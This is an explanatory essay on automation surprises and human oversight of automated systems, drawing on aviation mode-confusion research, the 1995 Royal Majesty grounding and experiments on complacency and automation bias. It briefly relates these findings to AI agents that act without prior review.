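# Failures of automated systems that act without review, and what they suggest for AI agents

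## What an automation surprise is

On an approach to Atlanta, an airline captain turned a knob on the autopilot panel to set a heading the crew might need later, and unknowingly pushed it in as well. The push switched the autopilot from following the runway's radio beam to holding the aircraft's current heading. Neither pilot noticed the change, and the aircraft drifted towards the approach path of the parallel runway.

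Engineers and psychologists use the term "automation surprise" for an event in which an automated system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints a pilot's safety report of one such event. The autopilot held a heading because a pilot had selected that function. Nothing on the aircraft had broken, and the autopilot worked as designed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a milder example in which a car's adaptive cruise control speeds up as the driver leaves a highway, because there is suddenly no car in front.

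Surprises do the most damage in systems whose output takes effect before a person has looked at it. An autopilot has already moved the aircraft by the time the pilots see the result. In 2012, software at the stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders before anyone stopped it. AI agents are language models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. They belong to this class of system whenever their users let them act without reviewing their actions first.

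### Three arrangements of review

Under *no review*, nobody looks at the individual action. For example, a thermostat turns on the boiler at five in the morning, and the household thinks about it only if the house is cold.

Under *review afterwards*, the action takes effect and a person can inspect it later. For example, a customer who pays the phone bill by automatic debit can check the bank statement at the end of the month and ask for a refund of any wrong charge.

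*Prior approval* means a person must agree to each action before the system carries it out. For example, a phone may display an update and install it only after the owner taps a button.

These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Some systems announce an action and allow a limited time to veto it. This amounts to prior approval if someone sees the announcement in time; otherwise, the action goes ahead without review. Review of an autopilot comes afterwards, even with two pilots in the cockpit, because they can see a turn only once the aircraft has begun it. Much then depends on how much harm can occur before someone checks the action, and on whether anyone can undo it. A bank can refund a charge, but an aircraft that has crossed into another's path needs room to move clear.

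### Where the term comes from

The vocabulary comes from aviation, where computers took over much of the flying during the 1980s. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, was uneasy about this early on. In 1980, he and Curry argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* that engineers could already automate many of the pilot's functions, and that the open question was whether they should.

Wiener then spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, one of the new "glass cockpit" aircraft with computer screens in place of many dials. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported that the pilots were enthusiastic on the whole but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Later researchers credit Wiener with reducing the pilots' unease to three questions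 about the machine: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) added a fourth: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input. The fourth question is about something that has already happened, and it leaves open whether the crew chose the mode deliberately, chose it by accident or had no part in the choice.

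Nadine Sarter and David Woods were already using the phrase "automation surprises" in that report, for incidents they had collected from airline pilots. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) then used it as the title of a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises*. Woods and Sarter (1998) explained the idea behind the phrase in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*.

On this account, an automation surprise starts well before anyone feels surprised. It starts when the user gives a wrong input, such as one that would have been right in a different mode, or when the machine changes mode by itself in response to its sensors and internal logic. From then on, what the system is doing and will do differs from what the users think they have set it to do, but at first the difference has no visible effect. According to Woods and Sarter, crews seldom discover it from the displays.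 They usually discover it when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they have lost some of the time they had to recover.

Woods and Sarter give three conditions under which surprises are most likely: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its user, the user's understanding of how it works is incomplete, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do. The Atlanta incident best fits the third. The pilot who wrote the report understood the knob well enough, though he or she complained that the cockpit had three similar ones. But the only direct sign of the change was a new label in a small window. The steering bar on the main display stayed centred because it now referred to the heading instead of the beam, and the map showed too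 wide an area for a small sideways drift to be visible. The pilot caught the error after seeing that the aircraft had not started to descend when it should have, and was already correcting it when an air traffic controller called to point it out.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) define a surprise more exactly in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*. They describe both a plausible mental model of the autopilot and the real autopilot as state machines, which list states and the events that lead from one to another. A computer then searches all possible sequences of events for any after which the two no longer match. Each such sequence is a potential surprise.

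Their example comes from a flight simulator. A captain set the climb to end at 5,000 feet, which armed a "capture" function. Some way below that altitude, the autopilot changed to a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed capture, though a pilot might reasonably suppose that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target. A tenth of a second after the change, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off and left nothing to end the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet and levelled at about 5,500 after the captain intervened. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but capture had armed and then disarmed. When Rushby and colleagues modified the design to remove this surprise, their search found another, and a further modification produced one more.

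People disagree about who is to blame for such a gap. Woods and Sarter heard designers say that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically, while other people blamed automation itself. Woods and Sarter reject both explanations and describe a breakdown in coordination between people and machine, to which training, procedures and displays all contribute. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still found two divergent approaches in the literature, one that compares an individual's thinking with a norm and one that treats making sense of a situation as work spread across people and equipment. The disagreement matters because an airline that blames the pilot will order more training, while one that blames poor coordination between pilot and machine has reason to ask the manufacturer for fewer modes and clearer displays.

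### Supervisory control

The pilots in these incidents had a different job from their predecessors. Sarter and Woods describe the change as a move from direct control of the aircraft to supervisory control, where a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the task.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in a strict and a looser sense. In the strict sense, the person sets the starting conditions, watches and adjusts from time to time, while the computer closes the control loop by measuring the process, acting on it and measuring again without help. In the looser sense, the computer prepares data for display and turns the person's commands into detailed actions, without immediate feedback to the person. In both senses, a computer stands between the person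 and the process, and Sheridan and Hennessy compare its role to that of a knowledgeable member of staff.

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. When the machine is reliable, monitoring takes up most of the supervisor's time, while diagnosis and intervention are needed rarely and at short notice.

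### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about what this does to the supervisor. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the five-page paper, and later writers on the subject keep returning to it. It deals mainly with the process industries, where operators monitor a plant from a control room, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge argues that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to design the operator out. She sees two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. The second is that designers can automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which the designer may have provided little support. Automation can make the difficult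 parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts.

Operators must still watch that the automatic system is working and take over, or call somebody who can, when it is not. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they build up this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

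When taking over, even a well-practiced operator lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who has to step in at once does not have that time. Operators usually have to step in because something is wrong, so the job demands more skill than average from people whom automation has left less skilled.

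People cannot pay effective attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens, so the designer adds an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes the decisions. If it decides faster than a person, and on more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, and then it is unclear whether to accept the operator's judgement or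 the computer's decision.

The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training that person. This is the least intuitive of the ironies and probably the most expensive to act on.

Bainbridge still recommends automating some responses. If a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, the shutdown should be automatic. A failure that unfolds within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, Bainbridge recommends that operators spend time at the manual controls in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, while admitting that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them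 by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

Bainbridge's paper offers thin evidence in places. Bainbridge says that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, and much of the argument is reasoning from how skill and memory work in general. The claim about fading skill may also be too broad. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides, distinguishes hand-eye skills, which last without regular practice once learned well, from recalling procedures and reasoning through a problem, which need it. This narrows Bainbridge's claim but does little to weaken it, because an operator who takes over must diagnose the problem first.

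*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to the people who try to fix such problems. When they use training, procedures, design and automation, they tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, but few of these remedies would work if people didn't adapt. Bainbridge had made a similar point about plants, which train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

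### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often or less closely than its error rate warrants, and so missing its failures. A bookkeeper who spot-checks one total in fifty is complacent if the software goes wrong every day, but sensible if it is almost never wrong. After an accident, it is easy to mistake sensible checking for complacency, because hindsight makes the missed sign look obvious. Wiener reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that many pilots were concerned about complacency early on, and also that the equipment worked "as advertised". Both findings fit Bainbridge's expectation that operators would stop monitoring effectively after a long run of acceptable performance, an idea that psychologists have since tested in experiments.

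Automation bias is using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It can persist when the evidence is in plain view. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes people who favour a system's suggestion despite contradictory information. Unlike a complacent supervisor, who looks too seldom, a biased one may watch the screen the whole time and treat what it shows as the answer.

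An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a driver sees that the car's blind-spot light is off, changes lanes without turning to look, and hits a motorcycle that the sensor missed.

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. One example, from Communications of the ACM, is motorists who follow a navigation system's directions when a glance at the road would show the mistake. A few have driven off a cliff or into oncoming traffic. The same error can occur when a person must approve a system's actions in advance. If the person takes the system's proposal as sufficient evidence that the action is right, the approval delays the action without checking it.

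## The Royal Majesty and the airline cockpit: machines that changed mode unnoticed

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers believed they were in the shipping lane to Boston, 17 miles further east, and the map on their console had shown the ship on its planned track all the way from Bermuda. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

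The ship was three years old and had an integrated bridge, which combined the radar, an electronic map and the autopilot in a single console. The autopilot could follow a stored route and correct for wind and current if it received the ship's true position. That position came from a satellite (GPS) receiver, and a second receiver, Loran-C, worked out the position from radio stations on land. The autopilot used only the receiver the crew had selected and did not compare the two.

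### A loose cable

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment beforehand and found it in "perfect" condition. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable from the GPS antenna came apart at its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not determine what had loosened it. The signal returned for a few minutes shortly after one o'clock and then failed for the rest of the voyage.

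Without satellite data, the receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading, speed and the time elapsed. If a ship steers north at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour) for two hours, the estimate puts it 30 nautical miles north of where it began, even if wind and current have also pushed it sideways. The fallback made sense when Raytheon designed the receiver in the 1980s, because the satellite network was incomplete and navigators routinely used dead reckoning.

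The Royal Majesty drifted off its track slowly. It was 17 miles off after 33 and a half hours, an average drift of about half a knot. At that rate it was 3 miles off after six hours and 12 miles off after a day. The NTSB calculated that the wind, which averaged about 16 knots from the east-northeast, could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 miles in a day. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides. The ship's actual path differed from the planned one by only about two degrees, and on the open sea the officers had no landmark that would have shown the difference.

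### How the autopilot came to trust an estimate

When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. Its screen, about three inches high, showed SOL, for an invalid satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning, in letters much smaller than the normal status information. The receiver stood in the chart room behind the console, so an officer in the console seat could not easily see the letters and probably would not have heard the chirps. The receiver also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid and closed a switch that could have triggered an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

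The autopilot did not react to the invalid marks because its manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to read them. Its designers expected a satellite receiver without a signal to send blank fields, stop sending or repeat the same position. Raytheon's receiver instead kept sending new positions and marked them invalid. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a satellite receiver to report that it was using dead reckoning. Each company had made an assumption about the other's equipment, and the autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned line while the ship drifted west.

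The autopilot did have a loud alarm for faulty positions, which sounded if its own dead-reckoned position differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now doing the same calculation from the same compass and speed sensor, so the two positions agreed almost exactly and comparing them was no longer an independent check.

The officers' past experience made the lack of an alarm more convincing. In the preceding months, satellite reception had often failed for a few minutes, making the map jump about and usually setting off the loud alarm. The officers called this "chopping", and the cruise line had moved the antenna in February to cure it. The officers had therefore learned to recognise bad satellite data by a jumping map and a loud noise, and on this voyage neither occurred. The NTSB linked this to a danger that Wiener and Curry had described in 1980, that people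 come to use a backup warning as their main source of information and stop looking at the primary one. The letters SOL and DR had also appeared during every episode of chopping, and the officers may have learned to pay them little attention.

### The checks on the bridge

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, whose small screen also displayed SOL and DR. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen these letters, though they knew what the letters meant. The hourly plot seemed to be a human check on the machine, but the officers were only copying its output by hand, so their positions matched the electronic map, which used the same receiver.

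Comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have been a real check. The officers expected the two receivers to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the US coast. The chief officer testified that he had compared them at five and six o'clock on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should by then have been about 14 miles apart. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup for use if the GPS failed, but he did not know that the GPS had failed.

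The depth sounder could also have revealed the error. Its alarm was still set to zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 metres below the keel. At the usual setting, it would have sounded several times as the ship crossed other shoals, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding. The officer on watch could have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

As the ship neared the coast, the master wanted to know when the officers saw the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane. At about 18:45, the chief officer found a radar target at roughly the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the buoy. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, but thought he didn't need to because its position matched the map and the GPS. The target was probably a different buoy marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lane. When the master asked again, the chief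 officer said that they had passed the buoy. He did not mention that he had identified it only by radar, and the master did not ask.

The second officer took over at eight o'clock and reduced the range of the radar from 12 miles to 6. Lookouts reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards several high red lights on the same side. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which could not normally be seen from the lane some 30 miles away. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing else. He never saw the second buoy of the lane, but twice told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

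The master visited the bridge at about 22:00, saw the ship on its planned route on the map and left ten minutes later. Shortly afterward, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer took no action, and the ship sailed through it. At 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly, and the master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

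### Mode errors

A mode error is an input that would have been right in another mode. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes one that Degani made while driving. He had set his car's cruise control at 40 miles per hour on a rainy night and later pressed the accelerator to keep up with traffic at 60. About ten miles later, having forgotten about the cruise control, he took an exit and lifted his foot to slow down. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed and the car lurched forward into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

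The controls of that car looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was waiting to resume. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted its next action from the controls, and would have had to remember what he had done earlier. The console of the Royal Majesty also looked the same whether the positions came from satellites or from dead reckoning. The officers had even less information than the driver, because the receiver had changed mode without any action of theirs to remember.

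Similar displays can mislead people who are actively choosing a mode. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg. According to the NTSB's summary, the French investigation found that the pilots had intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft displayed the two in almost the same way.

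### What airline pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods studied how well pilots understood such modes in the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, the computer that stores the route and can fly the aircraft along it. The system offered at least five ways to change altitude. It also changed mode without a command from the pilots, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or when its speed had to be kept within safe limits. Small labels on the main flight display showed which modes were in use.

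They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About 45% of them agreed that they still did not understand some of the system's modes and features. The pilots also reported particular surprises, and 28 of these reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the speed out of its permitted range. The system then dropped the selected rate and changed mode, and the aircraft could start to climb or descend much faster or slower.

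In another reported case, an outdated entry caused trouble much later. A controller had told the crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

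Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions, many who could recite how the system behaved in a normal take-off could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

They then tested 20 pilots individually on a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the parts of the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer noted what each pilot did and asked questions in quiet moments. Routine tasks, such as changing the route, troubled fewer than six of the 20. The unusual situations went much worse:

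| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed would push the thrust levers forward again |
| Predict the mode labels during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the important ones |
| State the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |
| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 of 20 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |

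During the final descent, the observer switched off the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The beam indicator and the steering bars then disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly, but concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

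Some pilots also entered a new target and then forgot to activate the mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, so practice helps with this type of error. Experience did less to make pilots aware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could fly for years using a few familiar modes and rarely meet a situation that revealed what they didn't know about the others.

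### How common such surprises are

Sarter and Woods report that in Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand. The 737-300 pilots gave broadly similar answers.

These percentages are shares of pilots, so they do not give a rate of surprises per flight. Only 15% of the 737-300 pilots returned the questionnaire, and those who had experienced problems may have been more likely to respond. But a survey can also miss problems that pilots are unaware of. Sarter and Woods found more and worse difficulties in the simulator than the questionnaires had led them to expect, though they had chosen situations likely to cause trouble. The figures also cover only two types of aircraft in the 1980s and early 1990s, so they are a weak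 guide to today's aircraft and training.

Accidents are even harder to use as a measure. Woods and Sarter cite analyses in which failures of human performance contributed to 70 or 75% of aviation mishaps, but these include errors of every kind, most of which may have nothing to do with modes. Their impression from simulators, airline operations and accident reports was that breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation happen occasionally, usually without serious consequences, and lead to an accident only when several other things also go wrong.

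### Inattentive officers or a poor display

The NTSB named several probable causes of the Royal Majesty's grounding: the officers relied too much on the automation, the cruise line had not trained them properly, the bridge system and its procedures had design flaws, and the second officer failed to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

There is a good case against the officers. They could have noticed the letters SOL and DR, which were on the screen for more than 33 hours. The lookouts reported what they saw. A bad display also does not excuse an officer who tells the master that he has seen a buoy when he has not. The master had tried to check the ship's progress by a means other than the map, and the false report made that check useless.

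But three watch officers missed the letters over nine successive watches, and so did the master. One person's lapse is a poor explanation for nine bad watches. The simulator results support this, since some pilots took minutes to notice a change on the display in front of them even though they knew they were being tested. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) calls poor awareness of modes "not simply a pilot problem".

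Woods and Sarter distinguish between data that is merely available and data that people can readily take in. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. The receiver's screen failed this test, because officers who came to copy down a latitude and longitude did not notice the change of mode. The second officer's map placed him 30 miles from Nantucket, so the red lights were a less obvious warning to him than they seem in hindsight. Even so, unfamiliar lights were a good reason to check the map.

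The two explanations apply best to different parts of the voyage. For more than a day at the start, the crew had no buoys or coastal lights to check the map against. The small letters on the receiver's display or a comparison with Loran-C could have exposed the error, but little else could, so the design deserves most of the blame for this period. From the early evening of 10 June, the crew had plenty of evidence that did not depend on the receiver, and ordinary watchkeeping would probably have prevented the grounding.

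The design faults were also easier to correct. According to the NTSB, an external alarm, or an internal one that kept sounding until somebody silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. An autopilot that compared the two receivers might also have prevented the accident. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had proposed that a later version automate the overseeing too.

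## Why people stop checking reliable machines: the experiments

The officers of the Royal Majesty missed the letters SOL and DR for more than 33 hours, but a single voyage is not enough to show why. They may have stopped looking because the equipment had worked well for so long, or they might have missed such small letters anyway. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations in the laboratory by having participants supervise a machine that fails at planned times and counting how many of the failures they catch.

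### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Twenty-four people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer. They had to keep a marker on target by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and watch engine gauges that software also monitored, all at the same time. When a reading went out of range, the software normally dealt with it, and the person had to step in only if it did not.

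Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For half the people, the software handled the same number each time, either 14 or 9, throughout all four half-hour sessions. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. People with the alternating software caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the constant software caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

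In a second experiment, another 16 people had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other work to do at the same time. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. People with nothing else to do managed it for half an hour at a time, though a watch at sea lasts much longer and the gauges in the experiment failed far more often than a ship's receiver.

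The experiment compared constant and varying reliability. When the software's performance was constant, people stopped watching it closely even though it missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes, which is unreliable by any ordinary standard. This shows that steady behaviour reduces checking, but not how much further checking falls as a machine gets better.

### One failure, and experienced supervisors

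In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the test more like real work by having the software fail only once in a 30-minute session, near either the beginning or the end. About half of the people who monitored the automated gauges while doing two other tasks missed the failure, and they missed it more often when it came late. People did better if they monitored the gauges by hand alongside the other tasks, or if monitoring the automated gauges was their only task.

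Using only one failure per session yields little data on each person, but it is more realistic than using several. A supervisor who has already caught several failures knows what they look like and expects more, while someone who has never seen one has to notice it without that knowledge or expectation.

Most of these volunteers had no flying experience, but Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found a similar effect in general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict less well than they did without the aid.

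Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. People who practice with a machine that mostly works usually get good results without checking it, and an hour in which nothing goes wrong gives them no reason to start checking.

### Following wrong advice

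In those experiments, the software either handled a problem or failed to. Many machines also give instructions, so people can make commission errors as well as omission errors. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began studying both types of error in the 1990s.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half the students had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. Of the 100 events over the eight flights, the aid was right about 88, gave no message on six and recommended the wrong response on six. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that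 the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. The aid also gave wrong advice six times. Students followed that advice 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

The 3% figure probably overstates how well the students without the aid did. They got about 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong, yet missed almost none of these six. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted any response to the six critical events as noticing, even a wrong one. The six may also have been easier than the rest. The aid clearly made people less vigilant, but the effect may be smaller than the gap between 41% and 3%.

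The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it, perhaps because that was easier than watching everything themselves. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both types. Those who thought it had failed more often made fewer errors, but the cause could run either way, since catching a failure also teaches a student that the aid fails.

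Professional pilots made the same errors in a more realistic simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested 25 pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft. In the events that tested for omission errors, the pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures. In another event, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal. Every pilot who reached this event shut down the engine.

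A pilot could reasonably shut down the engine in response to a message that was probably right, because an airliner can fly on one engine and a real fire is worse than an unnecessary shutdown. But many pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire when there had been none. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to recall the cues they would have expected to see. Supervisors who say after an accident that they checked may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

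### A second pair of eyes

Skitka tested whether two people catch more than one, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch for events and also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. The aid again missed six events and gave wrong advice on six.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed the wrong advice 3.25 times, or 54%. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the students in a pair were not making independent checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the published version of the study.

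The co-pilot had the same aid and was busy with 75 sums, which limits what an employer can conclude from this result. The 1993 experiments suggest that somebody with no other task would have caught much more. The result applies better to two colleagues who share a screen and each have other work. One of them may also do less because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

### Whether people look at all

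People could follow a computer's wrong advice either because they never look at the gauges or because they look and trust the computer more. The difference matters to a designer because a clearer gauge would help someone who hasn't looked, but would do little for someone who has looked and disbelieved it.

Skitka tested whether people favor a computer over gauges even when they don't have to check the gauges themselves. Seventy students read about an aircraft with smoke in the cabin, where the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down, varying the reliabilities across 18 versions of the question. The students mostly followed the more reliable source. When the two sources were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

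This favours the first explanation, that people who follow wrong advice usually have not checked it. But the students had both readings in front of them in plain words, with percentages attached, and had no aircraft to fly. In another experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that commission errors had both causes: people failed to take other information into account, and they believed that the aid had better judgement. The written scenarios show that people can weigh a machine's advice sensibly, but under time pressure they may not do so, even if they have seen the contrary evidence.

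### When a better machine leaves fewer errors

None of this means that people would do better without automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between Skitka's two groups of students should set off alarm bells about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. The averages in Skitka's report show where the errors fell:

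| Average errors per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| On the 88 events where the aid was right | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| On the 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 11.3 | 16.3 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about 6. On these figures, an aid that was right about 77% of the time would have caused as many errors as it prevented, if students had followed it just as readily. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that people did worse with automation than without it when it was right less than about 70% of the time.

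A simpler calculation applies when a machine does the work and a person checks it:

errors that get through = machine error rate × share of the errors that the person misses

Suppose a machine gets 10 actions in every 100 wrong and its supervisor misses 20% of these errors, so two errors per 100 actions get through. The manufacturer then improves the machine to get only 2 actions in 100 wrong. The supervisor, who now rarely finds anything, looks less often and misses 60% of the errors, so 1.2 errors per 100 actions get through. The machine's error rate fell by 80%, but the number of errors that got through fell by only 40%.

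If the manufacturer had cut the error rate only to 4 in 100, the same drop in checking would have let through 2.4 errors, more than the original 2. The benefit disappears when the share of errors missed rises by the same factor as the error rate falls. Here the error rate would have fallen by a factor of 2.5, so a rise in the missed share from 20% to 50% would have cancelled the benefit.

At worst, the supervisor misses every error the machine makes. The old machine and its supervisor together let through 2 errors per 100 actions, so a new machine that makes fewer than 2 per 100 is better even with no supervisor. Losing the check is most likely to cancel the gain when a machine improves moderately, enough for people to stop checking but not enough to do without them.

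In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable software may have left more malfunctions uncorrected. The alternating software failed on 28% of malfunctions on average and people missed 18% of those failures, so about 5 malfunctions in 100 went uncorrected. The better of the two constant versions failed on only 12.5%, but if people missed 67% of those failures, about 8 in 100 went uncorrected. This is a rough estimate, because the 67% is for both constant versions combined.

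The formula counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. A supervisor who misses many small mistakes and catches the one serious mistake has done well. The formula also gives a rate, not a total, and a company may give a better machine more work. If the rate of errors that get through falls from 2 to 1.2 per 100 actions, but the machine's workload rises from 100 to 1,000 actions a day, the number that get through rises from 2 to 12 a day.

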